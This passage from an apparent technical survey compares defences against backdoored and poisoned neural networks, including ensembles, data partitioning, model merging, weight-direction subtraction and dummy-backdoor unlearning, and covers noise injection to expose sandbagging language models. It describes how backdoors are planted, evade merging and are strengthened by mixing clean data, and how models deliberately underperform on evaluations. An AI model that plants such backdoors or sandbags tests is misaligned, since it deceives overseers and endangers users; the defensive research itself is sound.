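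They then attacked the CIFAR-10 network with altered images. In one medium-strength test, the original network classified 43.5% of these images correctly. One noisy copy classified 77.5% correctly, a vote of ten noisy copies 67.3%, and a vote of ten separately trained networks 84.8%. The vote of noisy copies may have done worse than the single copy because voting moved the results back towards the original network's answers.

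Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, tested "randomly perturbed ensembles" of VGG19, a large image classifier, on ImageNet. They set the standard deviation of the noise on each weight to a fixed percentage of that weight's size.

| Share of originally correct answers kept | Noise and copies in the ensemble | Noise with a single copy |
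|---|---|---|
| Over 99% | 5%, 7 copies | 3% |
| Over 98% | 11%, 63 copies | 5% |

These shares cover only the 35,104 of 50,000 test images that the original network got right. Accuracy over the whole test set therefore falls by at most 0.7 points in the first row and 1.4 points in the second. With the vote, the defender can add more noise for the same accuracy but has to run 7 or 63 networks on every image. Adding noise to the image instead of the weights gave the best results overall and needed only one network.

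Both teams measured the loss of accuracy on clean images, so those results carry over to backdoors, but the protection probably doesn't, because inputs with a backdoor trigger often cross the boundary between two labels by a large margin. An attacker computes an adversarial example for one network's exact weights, and it often barely crosses that boundary, so a small change to the weights can undo it. When Zhou and colleagues made some of their attacks aim for a larger margin, a single noisy copy soon did no better than the original network.

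### Splitting the training data

A defender who has the training data but can't find the poisoned examples in it can limit how many networks each example reaches. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

1. Compute a number from the content of each training example, such as the sum of its pixel values, and use it to assign the example to one of $k$ parts.
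2. Train one network on each part, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples.
3. Classify each input by a vote of the $k$ networks.

An example's part depends only on its own content, so inserting or removing one example changes one part, one network and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning label $a$ to the runner-up $b$, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the labels have $n_a$ and $n_b$ votes and ties go to $a$, the result therefore stays the same after $r$ changes as long as

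$$n_a - r \ge n_b + r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \le \frac{n_a - n_b}{2}.$$

If ties go to $b$, the defender subtracts one from the gap before halving it. With 50 networks and a vote of 33 to 9, the certificate covers 12 changes, or 11 if ties go to $b$. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the altered version to another. Even with a unanimous vote, the certificate covers at most $k/2$ changes.

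Unlike CRFL's, the certificate holds for deep networks and for triggers of any size. It also guarantees that, if the margin is large enough, an ensemble trained without the poisoned examples would have given a triggered image the same label. As with CRFL, that label can still be wrong.

More parts allow a larger certificate, but each network then learns from fewer examples. The table's last column gives the largest number of changes for which at least half the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

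| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

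On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, adding parts also lowered the number of changes tolerated, because the networks became too inaccurate to agree. Nine changes amount to four altered pictures, whereas many of the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier poisoned 2,500 pictures, or 5% of the training set. The guarantee is therefore useful against attackers who can insert only a few examples.

Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who change only labels, so every network can learn visual features from all the pictures and needs only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0%, and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels. The certificate does not cover most backdoor attacks, because they also add a trigger to the pictures.

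Bagging, an older method, trains each network on a random sample of the data. The samples overlap, so one poisoned example can affect several networks. Bagging's certificates hold only with high probability, and Levine and Feizi report that its median certificate is smaller on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) also uses each example to train several networks, but in a fixed pattern that yields stronger certificates than splitting the data into separate parts. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both partitioning methods are within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, if the networks learn from as few examples as possible. If the conjecture is right, large improvements must come from training methods that need less data.

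### Split data against real triggers

A certificate describes the worst case, so partitioning may stop attacks far larger than the certificate guarantees. Wang and Feizi (2023) tested this in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, using 1.28 million ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The trigger was a black square in the centre, either 16 pixels wide or a single pixel.

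| Parts | Clean accuracy | ASR, wide square, 32 poisoned pictures | ASR, wide square, 1,281 pictures | ASR, one pixel, 1,281 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 52.5% | 70.3% | 99.5% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 35.9% | 54.2% | 99.1% | 15.5% |
| 7 | 26.0% | 47.4% | 99.0% | 1.9% |
| 16 | 18.3% | 22.5% | 99.0% | 0.4% |

The assignment spreads the 1,281 poisoned pictures, only 0.1% of the training data, evenly across 16 parts, so each network trains on about 80 of them. That is enough to learn a conspicuous square but too few to learn a single pixel, so the defence removed the single-pixel backdoor and left the square one intact.

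Even splitting the training data into three parts reduced accuracy by 16.6 points, more than three times a 5-point limit. The loss depends on how much data the task needs. When Wang and Feizi counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's 100 best guesses out of 1,000, the loss with three parts was only 4.3 points. They suggest first training one network on a small fraction of the data, because if its accuracy is acceptable, the vote's should be too.

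The amount of computation need not grow as fast as the number of networks. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each layer by $\sqrt{k}$, which cuts both the computation and the number of weights in most layers by a factor of about $k$. Training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single one. Classifying 50,000 images still took longer with the 16 networks, at 78 seconds instead of 14, partly because some layers don't shrink as quickly.

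A defender who buys five full-size networks from different suppliers can't shrink them. Keeping all five loaded takes five times as much memory as one network, and processing each input takes five times as much computation. However, the ensemble's accuracy may rise if each network has learned from a full dataset.

### Connecting two networks with a curve

Combining the weights of several networks into one avoids these running costs. Zhao and colleagues' curve-fitting method, called mode connectivity repair, starts from two networks of the same design with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. It defines a curve between them,

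$$w(t) = (1-t)^2\, w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2\, w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where θ is a third set of weights that pulls the curve away from the straight line. The defender keeps both ends fixed and trains θ on clean images. Each training step picks a random $t$ and adjusts θ to reduce the loss of the network at that point. Afterwards, the defender chooses one point on the curve and discards the rest.

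At $t = 0.1$, the chosen network is $0.81\,w_1 + 0.18\,\theta + 0.01\,w_2$. Most of each weight comes from a backdoored network, but the contribution from $\theta$ was enough to disable the backdoor. The results below compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images. Before the repair, the two CIFAR-10 networks had 85% and 87% clean accuracy, and the two SVHN networks had 95% and 92%.

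| Clean images | CIFAR-10, curve: accuracy, ASR | CIFAR-10, fine-tuning: accuracy, ASR | SVHN, curve: accuracy, ASR | SVHN, fine-tuning: accuracy, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88%, 1.1% | 84%, 1.5% | 96%, 2.5% | 96%, 14% |
| 1,000 | 83%, 0.8% | 82%, 0.9% | 94%, 3% | 94%, 7% |
| 250 | 77%, 3.3% | 74%, 1.9% | 89%, 4.3% | 89%, 63% |
| 50 | 63%, 2.5% | 46%, 2.8% | 82%, 16% | 76%, 60% |

The repair did not reduce accuracy with 2,500 images, but with 250 images it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8 to 10 points. The curve's main advantage over fine-tuning was that it preserved more accuracy on CIFAR-10 and removed more of the backdoor on SVHN.

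Both ends of each curve had the same backdoor, so this method doesn't need independent networks. It relies on clean images to remove the backdoor, whereas a vote relies on the networks being independent. A defender with only one network can fine-tune a copy and draw the curve between the original and the copy.

Choosing $t$ is difficult without knowing the trigger. Points near the ends of the curve may keep the backdoor, and accuracy is usually lowest near the middle. Zhao and colleagues reported results at $t = 0.1$, 0.2 or 0.7, depending on the network. They also simulated an attacker who expected this defence and prepared two networks with a backdoored curve between them. The repair still worked, with 90% accuracy and an ASR of 3.8% at $t = 0.27$, but fewer points on the curve were safe.

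### Averaging a suspect model with others

Model merging needs no clean data and no training. Arora and colleagues took a backdoored language model and averaged each of its weights with the corresponding weights of other models for the same task. Developers already merge models for other reasons. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) notes that averaging several fine-tuned versions of one model often improves accuracy.

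If all $n$ models started from the same base weights $W_0$, and fine-tuning changed model $i$ by $\tau_i$, the merged model has the weights

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i.$$

Averaging the weights of $n$ models keeps the changes they all share at full size and shrinks a change found in only one to $1/n$ of its size. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) describes such models as nearly linear, meaning that mixing the weights of two of them roughly mixes their activations at every layer. Suppose a trigger adds 12 to the target label's score in only one model, and the correct label is normally 3 ahead. Merging three models reduces the increase to about 4, so the backdoor still works, but merging five reduces it to about 2.4, which is too small to change the label. If all five models had the same backdoor, the increase would stay at 12.

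Arora and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger on the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive. They merged each backdoored model with one clean model, then merged all five with the clean one.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR, one clean partner | ASR, all six merged | ASR, clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 59% | 13% | 9% |
| An inserted sentence | 100% | 35% | 4% | 4% |
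| Unusual sentence structure | 96% | 39% | 19% | 17% |
| Synonyms | 98% | 66% | 32% | 22% |
| Words linked to the target label | 82% | 58% | 48% | 41% |

Accuracy stayed at about 93% throughout. Merging with one clean model did not lower the ASR enough, but merging six models brought it close to the clean model's, even though five of the six had backdoors. This worked because each backdoor had a different trigger. On three other text tasks, average accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +1.0 points. The average ASR was again near the clean model's on two of these tasks, but on question answering it was 27%, compared with 15% for the clean model.

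The partners don't need the same training data. Merging with three clean models trained on other kinds of review lowered the rare-word backdoor's ASR to 13% and accuracy by 1.4 points. With only one of these partners, ASR stayed between 78% and 99.5%. Training length also affects the defence. In one test, merging a clean model trained for three epochs with a backdoored one trained for nine left an ASR of 67%.

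For chatbots, merging with one other model was sometimes enough. Arora and colleagues merged a clean model with one that produced a fixed malicious text when triggered, and the text appeared in 2% of triggered answers, down from 98.5%. On four general benchmarks, the merged model scored between the two original models. *BadJudge* (2025) proposes the same method, an equal-weight average of two models, for language models that grade other models' answers.

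Merging can also introduce a backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* points out that an attacker can compromise a merged model by contributing just one of its components, and that few defences against this exist. A defender who merges in models of unknown origin to weaken one backdoor may therefore add another.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) tested averaging against a backdoor designed for merged models.

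| Models merged | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 91.7% | 87.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0% |

The sharp fall between three and four models fits the idea that the backdoor's push must exceed a margin. All the rates are multiples of 1/24, which suggests a small test set. The paper also predicts that attackers could strengthen the backdoor to survive at lower weights. Even against this version of the backdoor, a defender would need at least four partner models with the same architecture and task but without the same backdoor, and that many may not exist for a specialised model.

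## Removing backdoors from language models

A defender who can't find enough partner models for merging has to repair the suspect language model alone or train a partner for it.

A language model writes by predicting one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. A backdoor can make a chatbot insult the user, add a line to a program or answer a request it would normally refuse. Neural Cleanse can check a classifier's labels one by one, but a language model has too many possible outputs for a defender to do the same.

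The trigger can vary just as widely. It may be a nonsense word, two phrases that must appear in different parts of the prompt, a Shakespearean style, a grammatical pattern or a topic such as a particular politician. The defender rarely has the supplier's training data, which may be private or far too large to check.

### Success and cost in generated text

In a language model, ASR is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. The measured ASR depends on how researchers detect that behaviour. If the backdoor produces a fixed phrase, they search the output for it. If it makes the model answer harmful requests, they often search for standard refusal phrases and count every answer without one as a successful attack.

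If strong weight noise reduces a model to gibberish, the fixed phrase disappears and the first kind of backdoor seems to have gone. The ASR of the second kind rises towards 100%, because gibberish contains no refusals. In both cases, the ASR is meaningless without a measure of how well the model still works.

Some triggers also work on models not trained to respond to them. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in the style of the Bible and gave them to a Llama model whose only backdoor responded to a nonsense word. The model answered 86% of them. Part of a style trigger's ASR may therefore come from weak refusal training rather than the backdoor. Eggen and colleagues' optimised image triggers similarly fooled clean networks.

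Utility is how well a model performs on ordinary prompts. For a text classifier, it is clean accuracy. For general knowledge, researchers often use MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. For chat, they use MT-Bench, in which another language model rates each answer for helpfulness, here on a scale from 0 to 10. A loss of 0.5 on that scale has no exact equivalent in percentage points, so a 5-point accuracy budget can't be applied to MT-Bench scores.

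Fine-tuning can also worsen a chatbot's refusal behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning can make the chatbot refuse fewer harmful requests, while fine-tuning on refusals can make it refuse harmless ones. MT-Bench measures the second problem only indirectly, as less helpful answers.

### Rounding, pruning and fine-tuning

Converting a model's weights to 4-bit numbers shifts nearly all of them slightly, as weak random noise does. Iwahana and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with 8 billion weights, after planting backdoors that made it answer harmful requests. They planted them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it:

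$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

A rank-8 LoRA update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR), then the MT-Bench score.

| Defence | Nonsense word | Shakespearean style | Grammatical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84%, 5.30 | 93%, 5.21 | 78%, 5.04 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 83%, 5.12 | 88%, 4.91 | 69%, 4.84 |
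| Pruning half the LoRA weights | 75%, 5.49 | 92%, 5.03 | 71%, 5.31 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58%, 5.40 | 88%, 5.44 | 24%, 5.32 |
| BEEAR | 8%, 1.59 | 59%, 4.74 | 16%, 4.56 |

Rounding lowered the attack success rate by 1 to 9 points and utility by 0.2 to 0.3. This is only indirect evidence about Gaussian noise, but it fits the earlier finding that small untargeted changes do not remove a backdoor that has a large margin. Fine-tuning did not harm utility, but its effect on the backdoor was inconsistent, as it often is with images.

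BEEAR is related to adversarial weight perturbation. It searches for a change to the activations in one middle layer that makes the model give harmful answers, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. It removed most of the backdoor triggered by the nonsense word, but left the chatbot nearly useless, with a score of 1.59.

### Noise as a test for hidden ability

Random weight noise has had more success at revealing what a language model can do. Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, but a model may look safer than it is if it deliberately does badly, which is known as sandbagging. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that noise should almost never improve a model by much if it isn't sandbagging. If noise does improve a model by much, it has probably disrupted something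 that was holding the model back.

They worked with eight models, from small ones to Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights. They raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, because the models became incoherent beyond that, and repeated the sweep with five sets of random draws. For each model and test they calculated the improvement ratio

$$\varphi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the accuracy without noise and $m$ is the highest accuracy of any noisy copy.

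Some models were instructed to answer incorrectly. Others were password-locked, or fine-tuned by their developers to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large was instructed to do its best, but then read a note saying that good mathematics results would prevent its deployment.

| Model and test | Reason for doing badly | Ratio, honest | Ratio, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
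| Llama 3 8B, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU | Instruction | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek 7B, mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, mathematics | Note about deployment | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Every sandbagging model improved more than its honest counterpart. Even a single sweep usually gave a ratio above the honest model's highest, from 61% of the time for Llama 3 8B to 100% for the password-locked Mistral 7B. A simple classifier using only the ratios distinguished the two groups with 96% accuracy, including for models left out of its training.

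Random guessing can inflate the ratios from multiple-choice tests. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 is possible only if it scored below 10% without noise, whereas guessing among four options gives 25%. Noise that stopped the model from following its instruction and left it guessing at random would therefore produce a ratio above 2.5. The mathematics test is better evidence because its answers are hard to guess. Without noise, Mistral Large solved two thirds of 30 problems, and two noisy copies solved all 30. If noise had no effect and the model had an independent two-in-three chance of solving each problem, a perfect score would occur in about 0.3% of experiments with 500 copies.

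A password-locked model resembles a backdoored one, with the password as the trigger and competent answers as the hidden behaviour. But the noise weakened the lock, which is the behaviour seen on ordinary prompts. Removing a backdoor instead requires eliminating the triggered behaviour while preserving the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues found that noise never improved the locked models when the password was present, but a test of removal would have needed to measure how quickly noise worsened their performance in that condition.

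The method also needs only one good copy among hundreds, which the tester can recognise by its score. The best σ was 0.0004 for one model and 0.0052 for another, so the tester has to search for it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no equivalent score to identify a copy without the backdoor.

It is also unclear how well the method works on sandbagging that a model learns during its main training. Tice and colleagues had only one case in which nobody had told or trained the model to do badly. They expect weaker results on harder tasks such as software engineering, where noise may destroy the ability before it disrupts whatever hides it.

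### Diluting the backdoor with a clean model

Lethe, named after the river of forgetfulness in Greek myth, combines the suspect model with a partner that the defender trains. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, designed it for a customer who sends data to an outside company for fine-tuning and can afford to train only on a small part of that data. It works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model with LoRA on 10% of the data, all of it clean.
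2. Merge this clean model with the one that the company returned.
3. For each prompt, pick out the keywords, look them up in a dictionary and add their definitions to the prompt.

The definitions are meant to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. The merging formula is

$$W' = \frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin \varphi}\, W_{\text{suspect}} + \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin \varphi}\, W_{\text{clean}},$$

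where φ is now the angle between the two lists of weights and $t$ sets the share of the clean model. For a small angle, the two fractions are close to $1-t$ and $t$, and the result is nearly an ordinary weighted average.

Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The table shows some of the results for Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1, both with 7 billion weights.

| Model, task and trigger | ASR, before and after | Utility, before and after |
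|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, emotions in tweets, several words | 100%, 3% | 91%, 93% |
| Llama-2, film reviews, edited weights | 100%, 2% | 72%, 82% |
| Llama-2, chat, topics spread over several turns | 38%, 8% | 95%, 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1, chat, topics spread over several turns | 75%, 16% | 74%, 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1, chat, added sentence | 5%, 0% | 93%, 79% |
| Llama-2, writing code, chosen phrases | 29%, 4% | 12.8%, 11.6% |

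Utility often rose, but mainly where the attack had damaged the model. The weight-editing attack had left Llama-2 with only 72% accuracy on film reviews, and merging recovered part of that loss. On models without a backdoor, Lethe changed accuracy by less than one point in both cases tested. The 14-point loss on DeepSeek-R1 is still a concern, because the backdoor there had hardly worked before the defence. On the coding task, the models solved so few problems that the loss amounts to two programs out of 164.

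Merging accounts for most of the reduction in ASR. On the emotion task, merging alone cut Llama-2's ASR from 100% to 13%, definitions alone cut it to 98%, and the two together cut it to 3%. The effect of merging is surprisingly large given that only one other model was merged in. In the earlier merging example, the clean model's share would have to exceed 75% before the backdoor failed. At that share, the merged model is mostly the defender's own clean model, and the defender might do as well using the clean model alone. The paper's main results don't compare the merged model with the clean model alone.

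An attacker who expects merging can prepare by subtracting a clean model's weights from the backdoored ones. Against this attack, Lethe still reduced the ASR to between 9% and 15%.

### Subtracting the backdoor's direction

A defender who offers repairs as a service may have no clean data for the customer's task. Largely the same team designed ProtoPurify for this case. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, found that different attacks shift a model's weights in similar directions, so that a defender can learn the direction from practice backdoors and then look for it in a suspect model. The procedure has a preparatory stage and a repair stage:

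1. Take a clean base model and fine-tune it twice on the same public dataset, once with a practice backdoor and once without. The difference between the two sets of weights, $v = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$, is a backdoor vector.
2. Repeat this with other attacks and average the vectors for each dataset. The averages are the prototypes.
3. Subtract the base model's weights from those of the suspect model, and choose the prototype that points in the most similar direction to this update.
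4. Find the layer at which the similarity rises sharply, and leave the layers below it alone.
5. In the remaining layers, split each matrix of changes into separate components and shrink those that match the prototype.

The last step uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns with strengths $\lambda_i$:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \lambda_i\, a_i b_i^\top.$$

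The defender calculates how strongly each pattern overlaps with the prototype. If the overlap is unusually large for that matrix, the defender replaces the pattern's strength $\lambda_i$ with $(1-\alpha)\lambda_i$. Suppose a matrix has three patterns with strengths of 5, 3 and 2, and only the last matches the prototype. With α = 0.9, the repaired matrix has strengths of 5, 3 and 0.2. Values of α between 0.9 and 1 worked best, and accuracy quickly collapsed above 1.

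The subtraction in step 1 is essential. When Chen and colleagues used the backdoored model's whole update as the vector, the repair also removed what the model had learned about its task. On the emotion data, accuracy fell below 25% for all four attacks.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with four attacks on each of five classification tasks. For each task, they left out any prototype that came from that task. They also retested Lethe. The averages below are calculated from their individual results.

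| Average over 20 tests | Llama 3 8B: ASR, accuracy cost | Mistral 7B: ASR, accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97%, – | 94%, – |
| Lethe | 26%, 14.2 points | 36%, 21.4 points |
| ProtoPurify | 10%, 1.5 points | 14%, 2.5 points |

In the classification tests, the attack success rate was below 10% in only 16 of 40 cases and reached 33%, although the paper's summary gives a rate below 10% and a utility loss under 3%. The largest loss of accuracy was 9.6 points. One attack had damaged the Llama models so badly that the repair restored some accuracy. Excluding that attack, the average accuracy loss on Llama 3 was 3.7 points.

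The chat results support the summary better. Using prototypes from the classification tasks, ProtoPurify brought all six chat backdoors to between 6% and 9% and lowered utility by at most 4.4 points. It lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 2.6 points on two models without a backdoor.

Lethe did far worse in these tests than in its own paper, most likely because of the clean data. Plain fine-tuning had mostly preserved or improved accuracy in that paper, but in one of the new tests it cut accuracy from 94% to 2%, which suggests that the clean examples came from a different task. If so, Lethe works well only for customers who have kept some of the original data.

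Once the prototypes exist, repairing a model takes five to ten minutes. However, the prototypes work only for models with the same architecture. The method also changes only what fine-tuning added to the base model, so it could not remove a backdoor that was already in the base model.

OrthoPurify applies a similar idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In these models, a small network called an adapter converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Developers often train only the adapter. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the five main directions in which training changed the adapter's weights, with and without a backdoor. Most differed by less than 30 degrees, but one direction from the backdoored adapter was more than 70 degrees from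 any in the clean update.

The defender doesn't need a fully trained clean model to find this direction. Two training steps on eight examples each were enough to identify it almost exactly, because the main directions of an update emerge early. The method then removes everything in the update $\Delta W$ that lies along the suspicious directions, which form the columns of $D$:

$$W' = W - \Delta W D D^\top.$$

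On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model of this type, the removal cut the ASR to about zero for all six attacks. Yang and colleagues report a similar result on Qwen3-VL-8B, with ordinary performance preserved. They also tested four defences first developed for image classifiers: fine-tuning, fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning and channel Lipschitz pruning. All four left at least 93% of the update's squared size along the suspicious directions, whereas OrthoPurify left at most 17%. Keeping only the suspicious directions gave a weak backdoor, so the attack also depends on changes that serve the normal task.

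### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still train a model to ignore a different one. Iwahana and colleagues found that two backdoors with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways. They measured the average change that each trigger caused at each layer and compared the directions. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, and still 0.6 to 0.8 for a nonsense word and a writing style. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.)

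They therefore use 200 examples to plant a dummy backdoor with a trigger they choose, then fine-tune the model on 200 more that pair the dummy trigger with a normal answer. This second stage removes the dummy backdoor, and also removes the unknown one if the two rely on enough of the same mechanisms inside the model. For backdoors that make the model give harmful answers, the normal answer is a refusal. The table shows results averaged over three kinds of unknown trigger.

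| Model | ASR, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85%, 3% | 5.18, 5.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82%, 2% | 5.14, 5.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 73%, 0.3% | 4.60, 4.08 |

On Llama, the method did better than all four defences in the earlier table, and both stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. Mistral's score fell by about 0.5, or 11%. In a separate test, where the backdoor made the model give wrong answers, Mistral also lost 8 points of accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems.

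The method's main weakness is that the defender has to guess the attacker's goal. When the dummy backdoor produced an insult and the unknown one unlocked harmful answers, removing the dummy left the unknown backdoor with attack success rates of 62%, 48% and 84% on the three models, compared with 80% to 83% before removal. A defender could plant several dummies with different purposes, but this would take more training and might reduce utility further. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about the method and design a backdoor with unusual activations.

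In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect between backdoors with different purposes. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. Two made the model switch to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to capitals or lower case. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model further on ordinary web text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and the normal continuation left in place.

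On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger had no such effect, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the suppression. However, the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the other kinds were removed, even though removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others.

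To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal moved the activations in every component of the network. If $d_i^{(l)}$ is the average movement in component $l$ during removal $i$, the distance between two removals is

$$\sum_l \left| d_i^{(l)} - d_j^{(l)} \right|.$$

Removing one backdoor usually left another intact unless the removal was close enough, by this measure, to the one designed for the other backdoor, whose ASR then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and ASR was about 0.9 on the Llama and Qwen models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was about 0.7 on Gaperon, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during its original training, but removing either language backdoor still removed the other.

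Removing the backdoors hardly affected utility. Benchmark scores mostly stayed within a point of those for the control model, which had the same extra training without triggers. However, the training that planted the backdoors had already reduced MMLU scores from 60.3% to 54.0% for the smaller Qwen model and from 74.7% to 70.0% for the larger one, though Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.9 points. A defender who planted backdoors this way would also face that loss of accuracy.

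Bouger and colleagues propose planting and removing backdoors as a vaccination, but their experiments show only that removing one backdoor can also remove others already in the model. Almost all their triggers were sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore rare words in general. When the researchers replaced one trigger with a row of owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the backdoor with the emoji trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* provides better evidence for the complete procedure, but only where the defender correctly guesses the backdoor's purpose.

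### When clean data strengthens the poison

Mixing suspect training data with clean data can strengthen a backdoor rather than weaken it. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples that have little or no effect alone can create a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind. With a fixed set of poisoned examples, the backdoor became stronger as the researchers added more clean ones. In a training set of fixed size, it was strongest at an intermediate share of poisoned examples and nearly absent when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

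In one experiment the poisoned examples were lists of numbers, and the hidden behaviour was answering in German. A model fine-tuned on these lists answered in German only when the training mixture also included clean data, and the effect depended on the trigger in the poisoned lists.

The proposed explanation is that a model learns the role of a trigger from the contrast between examples with and without it. If every example contains the trigger, the data doesn't distinguish the trigger from the task, and training tends to link the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the behaviour occurs only with the trigger.

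A small invented regression illustrates this. On a poisoned example, the strength of the behaviour is $3a + b$, where $a$ is the weight on the task and $b$ is the weight on the trigger. The task has the larger coefficient because it is the more prominent feature. Training has to make this sum equal 1 while keeping $a^2 + b^2$ as small as possible.

| Invented example | Weight on the task, $a$ | Weight on the trigger, $b$ |
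|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples only | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Poisoned and clean examples | 0 | 1 |

The behaviour is absent from the clean examples, so they add the condition $3a = 0$, and the trigger then has to account for all of the behaviour. On a different task, where only the trigger is present, the behaviour becomes ten times as strong.

Lethe dilutes the backdoor by averaging the weights of two finished models, one of which never trains on poisoned data, so this finding doesn't contradict its results. The danger comes from mixing clean and poisoned data before or during training. A developer who trains a trial model on a suspicious batch alone may see no backdoor, accept the batch and then combine it with clean examples that make the backdoor appear. An imperfect filter could have a similar effect if it removes most of the poison from a heavily poisoned dataset but leaves a moderate share.

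The type of clean data also matters. The effect was strongest when the clean examples matched the poisoned ones in task and format, which is the kind of data a careful developer would normally choose. Unrelated instructions weakened the backdoor but didn't fully remove it. In the German experiment, deleting the trigger from every poisoned example eliminated the effect, but a defender can do that only after finding the trigger.

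## Comparing the defences on the same models and choosing one

A defender can't rank these defences by comparing figures from separate papers. In four sets of tests, mostly on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) after fine-pruning was 67%, 39%, 22% and 21%. The change in clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.9. The method was nominally the same each time, so most of the variation must come from differences in how researchers set up the tests. Studies that run several defences on the same backdoored networks remove some of these differences.

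### Why the figures don't line up

A defence's average results depend heavily on which attacks a paper tests. Wu and colleagues found that most defences did worse against Blended, which spreads a pattern over the whole image, than against BadNets, which adds a small patch. This was true on all four of their datasets, so a paper that tests mostly small patches will report better averages than one that tests whole-image patterns. According to Abad and colleagues, most papers test only attacks that relabel the poisoned images, and hardly any test an attacker who knows the defence.

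The size of the clean set can matter as much as the method. Zhu and colleagues, who developed FT-SAM, tested ordinary fine-tuning on a network with an input-aware backdoor, whose trigger varies from image to image. With a clean set 10% of the size of the training data, fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 98% to 10%. With 5% the ASR fell only to 66%, and with 1% only to 70%. FT-SAM reduced it to about 1% at all three sizes.

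Researchers also set different limits on how much accuracy a model may lose. Hong and colleagues allowed a drop of 5 points in their noise test, while Schneider and colleagues stopped every defence at a drop of 2 points.

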